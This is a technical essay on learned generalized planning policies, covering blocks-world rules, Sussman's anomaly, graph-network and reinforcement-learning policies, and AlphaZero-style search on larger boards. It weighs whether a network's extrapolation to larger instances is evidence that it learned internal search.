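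*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) states that a policy solves every instance in a class if and only if it is closed, safe and acyclic. Roughly, this means that the policy always has a next action until it reaches the goal, never enters a state from which the goal is unreachable, and never returns to an earlier state. A policy can meet these conditions without examining any future states. *GenePlan* (2026) defines a generalized plan more broadly, as any function that turns every instance into a valid plan. This definition would also include a program that uses search.

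### A rule for stacking blocks

The standard example is the blocks world, where blocks stand in towers on a table. A move takes a block with nothing on top of it and puts it on the table or on another uncovered block. Here is a start and a goal for six blocks:

```
start            goal

                 c   a
a   b   c        b   e
d   e   f        d   f
```

The simplest method for solving a blocks-world problem is to put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) notes that this takes at most $2m$ moves for $m$ blocks, and that a program can write out the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem.

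A policy that reacts only to the current state needs a small change, because a half-built tower does not reveal whether the policy should be building or dismantling. Call a block "in place" if it and everything below it are already where the goal requires. The policy is then:

1. If an uncovered block is out of place and not on the table, move it to the table.
2. Otherwise, find an out-of-place block whose destination is uncovered and in place, and move it there.

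In the example, d and f are in place from the start. The policy moves a, b and c to the table, then puts b on d, c on b, e on f and a on e, for seven moves in total.

The policy works for any number of blocks. Everything above an out-of-place block is also out of place, so the first step can always continue until all such blocks are on the table. After that, the lowest missing block of any unfinished tower has an uncovered destination. No block moves more than twice, and every out-of-place block has to move at least once, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

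The policy selects moves without looking ahead, but deciding whether a block is in place can require checking every block below it, which takes longer for taller towers.

The same policy solves Sussman's anomaly, a small problem known to be difficult for early planners. Block c stands on a, b is on the table, and the goal is to have a on b and b on c. A planner that achieves one part of the goal at a time may put a on b first and then have to undo this to put b on c. The policy puts c on the table, then b on c, then a on b, which is the shortest plan.

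Finding the shortest plan is much harder in general. The six-block example takes only five moves if a goes to the table first. Then b can go on d, c on b, e on f and a on e. Starting with b or c takes at least six moves. Blocks a and b are in each other's way, and so are a and c. Gupta and Nau call such a circular obstruction a deadlock. One move to the table can break several deadlocks, and the need to choose the fewest such moves makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

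If any valid plan is acceptable, the blocks world is a counterexample to the premise that the general algorithm for a planning task is search. Dead-end filling is already a counterexample for mazes, but the blocks world is closer to what people usually mean by planning because it requires a sequence of actions that can interfere with one another.

### Learning from the distance to the goal

Networks can learn general policies from small instances. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained graph networks to estimate how many steps a state is from the goal. The policy then moves to whichever possible next state has the lowest estimate. For the task of uncovering one block $x$ with a robot hand, a suitable function is

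$$V = 2n + H,$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks above $x$, and $H$ is 1 if the hand holds a block and 0 otherwise. Picking up the top block lowers $V$ by 1, and so does putting it down away from $x$. Putting it back on the tower raises $V$. The function works for a tower of any height.

The researchers trained on problems with 2 to 9 blocks and tested on ones with 12 to 17. Across 11 tasks of this kind, their best networks solved all 306 larger test problems, 300 of them in the fewest possible steps. The six longer plans were all in a domain where several rovers each have their own map. That domain requires a kind of feature that standard graph networks cannot compute.

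Many of these problems were larger than the training problems but not much harder. The shortest plans for all 306 problems total 1,462 steps, an average of fewer than five per problem, and in several tasks the plan length has a small fixed limit. The result is stronger for tasks such as putting one given block on another, where the shortest plans averaged about 14 steps.

Ståhlberg and colleagues also checked whether the trained networks encoded the quantities in their hand-derived formulas. For the task of uncovering a block, a linear readout recovered the two relevant quantities with a total error of only 0.16 on the test states. This is some evidence that the network learned something close to the formula.

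The policy looks one step ahead. A program outside the network lists the possible next states, and the network scores each of them. One could call this a search of depth one, but the depth stays the same however long the solution is.

### Learning by trial and error

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) trained similar networks by reinforcement learning, without giving them correct plans. It tested each policy both by sampling each move from the network's probabilities and by taking the most likely move that did not lead back to a state already visited. The table gives results for one of the paper's two training methods.

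| Domain | Trained on | Tested on | Solved, random draw | Solved, no revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% | 100% |
| Operating a lift | up to 8 floors | up to 59 floors | 100% | 100% |
| Visiting cells of an open grid | up to 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 to 10 × 10 | 96% | 100% |
| Collecting rewards among obstacles | width up to 10 | width 15–25 | 47% | 80% |
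| Tightening nuts with spanners | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 68% | 68% |
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | smaller instances | larger instances | 0% | 36% |

The blocks-world result is convincing at the sizes tested. The network gave each chosen move a probability of practically 100%, so neither luck nor the ban on revisiting states explains its success. However, the network has 30 layers, and information travels about one block up or down a tower per layer, so it probably can't check towers much taller than 30 blocks. A test with at most 20 blocks in total would not reveal this limit.

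The ban on revisiting states made a large difference for deliveries, where the plans were 64 times as long as the shortest ones. A policy that moves aimlessly but never returns to the same state can eventually reach the goal by chance. Search programs also keep lists of visited states, so part of this score comes from a search-like component that the experimenters added.

Some of the failures had causes unrelated to planning ability. The reward collector could not move towards rewards too far away for its number of layers. The delivery network could not detect whether a vehicle carrying a package was in the right city. Adding this fact to the input and changing the training objective raised its score to 100%. The spanner policies failed when there were more nuts or spanners than in training, apparently because training had included too few states from which the goal was unreachable.

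### Imitating a planner

A policy can also learn from a program that searches. *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) trained convolutional networks to imitate an ordinary planner on 9 × 9 Sokoban levels. On its own, the best network solved 97% of new levels with one box and 87% of those with two.

The network can run on larger grids because it passes only the features around the agent's position to its final layers. However, the reported results for larger Sokoban levels come from A\* search guided by the network's estimate of the plan length. They show that the estimate remains useful on larger grids, but not how well the policy would do there without search.

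Groshev and colleagues also tested policies on the travelling salesperson problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. As the number of places grew, the length of the network's trips rose about half as fast as that of a rule that always goes to the nearest unvisited place. They concluded that the network had learned some type of lookahead planning. But the comparison shows only that the network was better than one simple rule. A rule that uses the whole map could have the same advantage without considering future moves.

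### Larger Othello and Gomoku boards

Adding search to a network makes the network's own ability harder to measure. In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) adapted AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, to boards of any size. They replaced its convolutional network with a graph network and trained the program on Othello boards up to 8 × 8 and Gomoku (five in a row) boards up to 9 × 9.

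The network estimates who will win and gives each move $a$ in a position $s$ a probability $P(s,a)$. A tree search then chooses the move by repeating three steps 100 times:

1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest $Q + U$ until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network on that position.
3. Use its estimate of the winner to update $Q$, the average result, for every move that led there.

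The term $U$ favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried:

$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N$ counts how often the search has tried each move, and $c$ is a constant. In the actual game, the program favours the move with the highest count.

The complete system won more than 75% of its games against a hand-written opponent on boards of up to 20 × 20. It also scored 54% on 16 × 16 Othello boards, and 84% on 20 × 20 boards, against versions of AlphaZero that had trained for about ten times as long on those sizes. The score may be higher on the larger boards because AlphaZero needed more training there, rather than because the system got better with size.

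All of these scores include the tree search, even those in the graph labelled as the network's skill during training. The only evidence about the network alone comes from artificial Othello boards of one pattern, ranging from 6 × 6 to 350 × 350. At almost every size, the network's internal features for one good move and one bad move were easy to tell apart. This suggests that some of what it learned carries over to other sizes, but a test of two moves in one pattern doesn't show that the network can play well without search.

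The network must have contributed something on larger boards, though. A 17 × 17 Gomoku board has 289 squares, so 100 rounds of search can't try every opening move even once, and the network's probabilities largely determine which ones the search tries. Search was not enough by itself, since a version that based these probabilities only on sampled parts of the board scored 31% against the hand-written opponent, compared with 80% for the complete system. Testing the graph network with the search switched off would have measured its contribution directly.

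The designers wrote the system's search procedure, which already worked on boards of any size, so the system's success on larger boards is not evidence that training produced search inside the network.

### Requiring the shortest plan

Someone who takes extrapolation as evidence of search could reply that the blocks world is easy only because the test accepts any valid plan. If only the shortest plan counts, the table-first policy fails on the six-block example, because it takes seven moves and the shortest plan takes five.

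This stricter scoring rule separates some policies. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites earlier experiments in which the table-first method produced plans about 1.22 times as long as the shortest ones. The reinforcement-learning policy of Ståhlberg and colleagues took a total of 450 steps on 16 problems with several goal towers, where the minimum was 448, so it had evidently learned something better than the table-first method.

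Finding short plans doesn't always require search. The 2021 networks found the shortest plan for 300 of 306 problems by comparing only the next states. Shortest plans are mostly easy to compute for those tasks, so the claim that short plans require search has to be limited to domains where they are hard to compute.

Even in a hard domain, many instances are easy. Gupta and Nau proved that a simple rule finds the shortest plan for any blocks-world problem without deadlocks: move a block directly to its final place whenever possible, and otherwise move one to the table. Deadlocks require a choice of which block to put down, but an arbitrary choice may still be right. A policy could therefore score well on randomly chosen problems by following a rule like this.

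Comparing plan lengths with the shortest possible may also become less informative as problems grow. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux (1996) compared several fast methods on problems with many blocks. Relative to the shortest plans, the methods' average plan lengths were very close to one another and well below the worst case of twice the minimum. Slaney and Thiebaux conjectured that, in the limit, the simplest method could be as good on average as an optimal one. If so, large random problems would be a poor test of whether a policy searches, even if the test measured plan length.

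Checking whether a plan is the shortest is also difficult on the largest instances. In the test with several towers, a conventional planner with ten minutes per problem found the minimum for only 16 of 26 problems. The network also solved the other ten, but the test doesn't show whether its plans for them were the shortest.

Networks that search can also fail under the stricter rule, because a modest number of steps is very probably not enough for every instance, as with Sokoban. Training for the shortest plans can hurt generalization too. Adding the missing fact about cities brought the delivery policy to 91%, and it reached 100% only when Ståhlberg and colleagues trained it to reach the goal without going in circles rather than to minimize the number of steps. Its plans were then about 11% longer than the shortest ones.

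### Choosing domains without a known simple policy

Researchers can also test on domains with no known simple policy, such as Sokoban, where search is a more plausible explanation for success. But a domain that is hard in general can still contain many levels that a simple policy solves.

Groshev and colleagues found that a planner was slow on levels with large open rooms because it had many possible moves to consider. Their network often solved these levels because a simple policy was enough. In one example, the planner took 8.6 seconds to solve an open level with a 51-step solution, but only 1.6 seconds to solve a level of small connected rooms with a 65-step solution. A planner's running time therefore doesn't reliably show whether a network has to search.

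Their network did fail on some two-box levels where choosing which box to move first required looking more than 20 steps ahead. These levels are better tests because an early mistake becomes visible only much later. But, as with the lookahead tests on graphs, a network that fails them could still be searching fewer steps ahead. The researchers also suggested that such levels were rare in training.

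A designer could build similar tests in the blocks world by selecting problems where the first move decides whether the shortest plan is still possible. In the six-block example, only one of the three uncovered blocks is the right one to put on the table, so an arbitrary choice is right a third of the time. However, a rule that moves the block involved in the most deadlocks would choose correctly without looking ahead. The designer could then add problems where this rule gives the wrong answer. Each addition makes search a better explanation for a high score, but it rules out only the shortcuts the designer has thought of.
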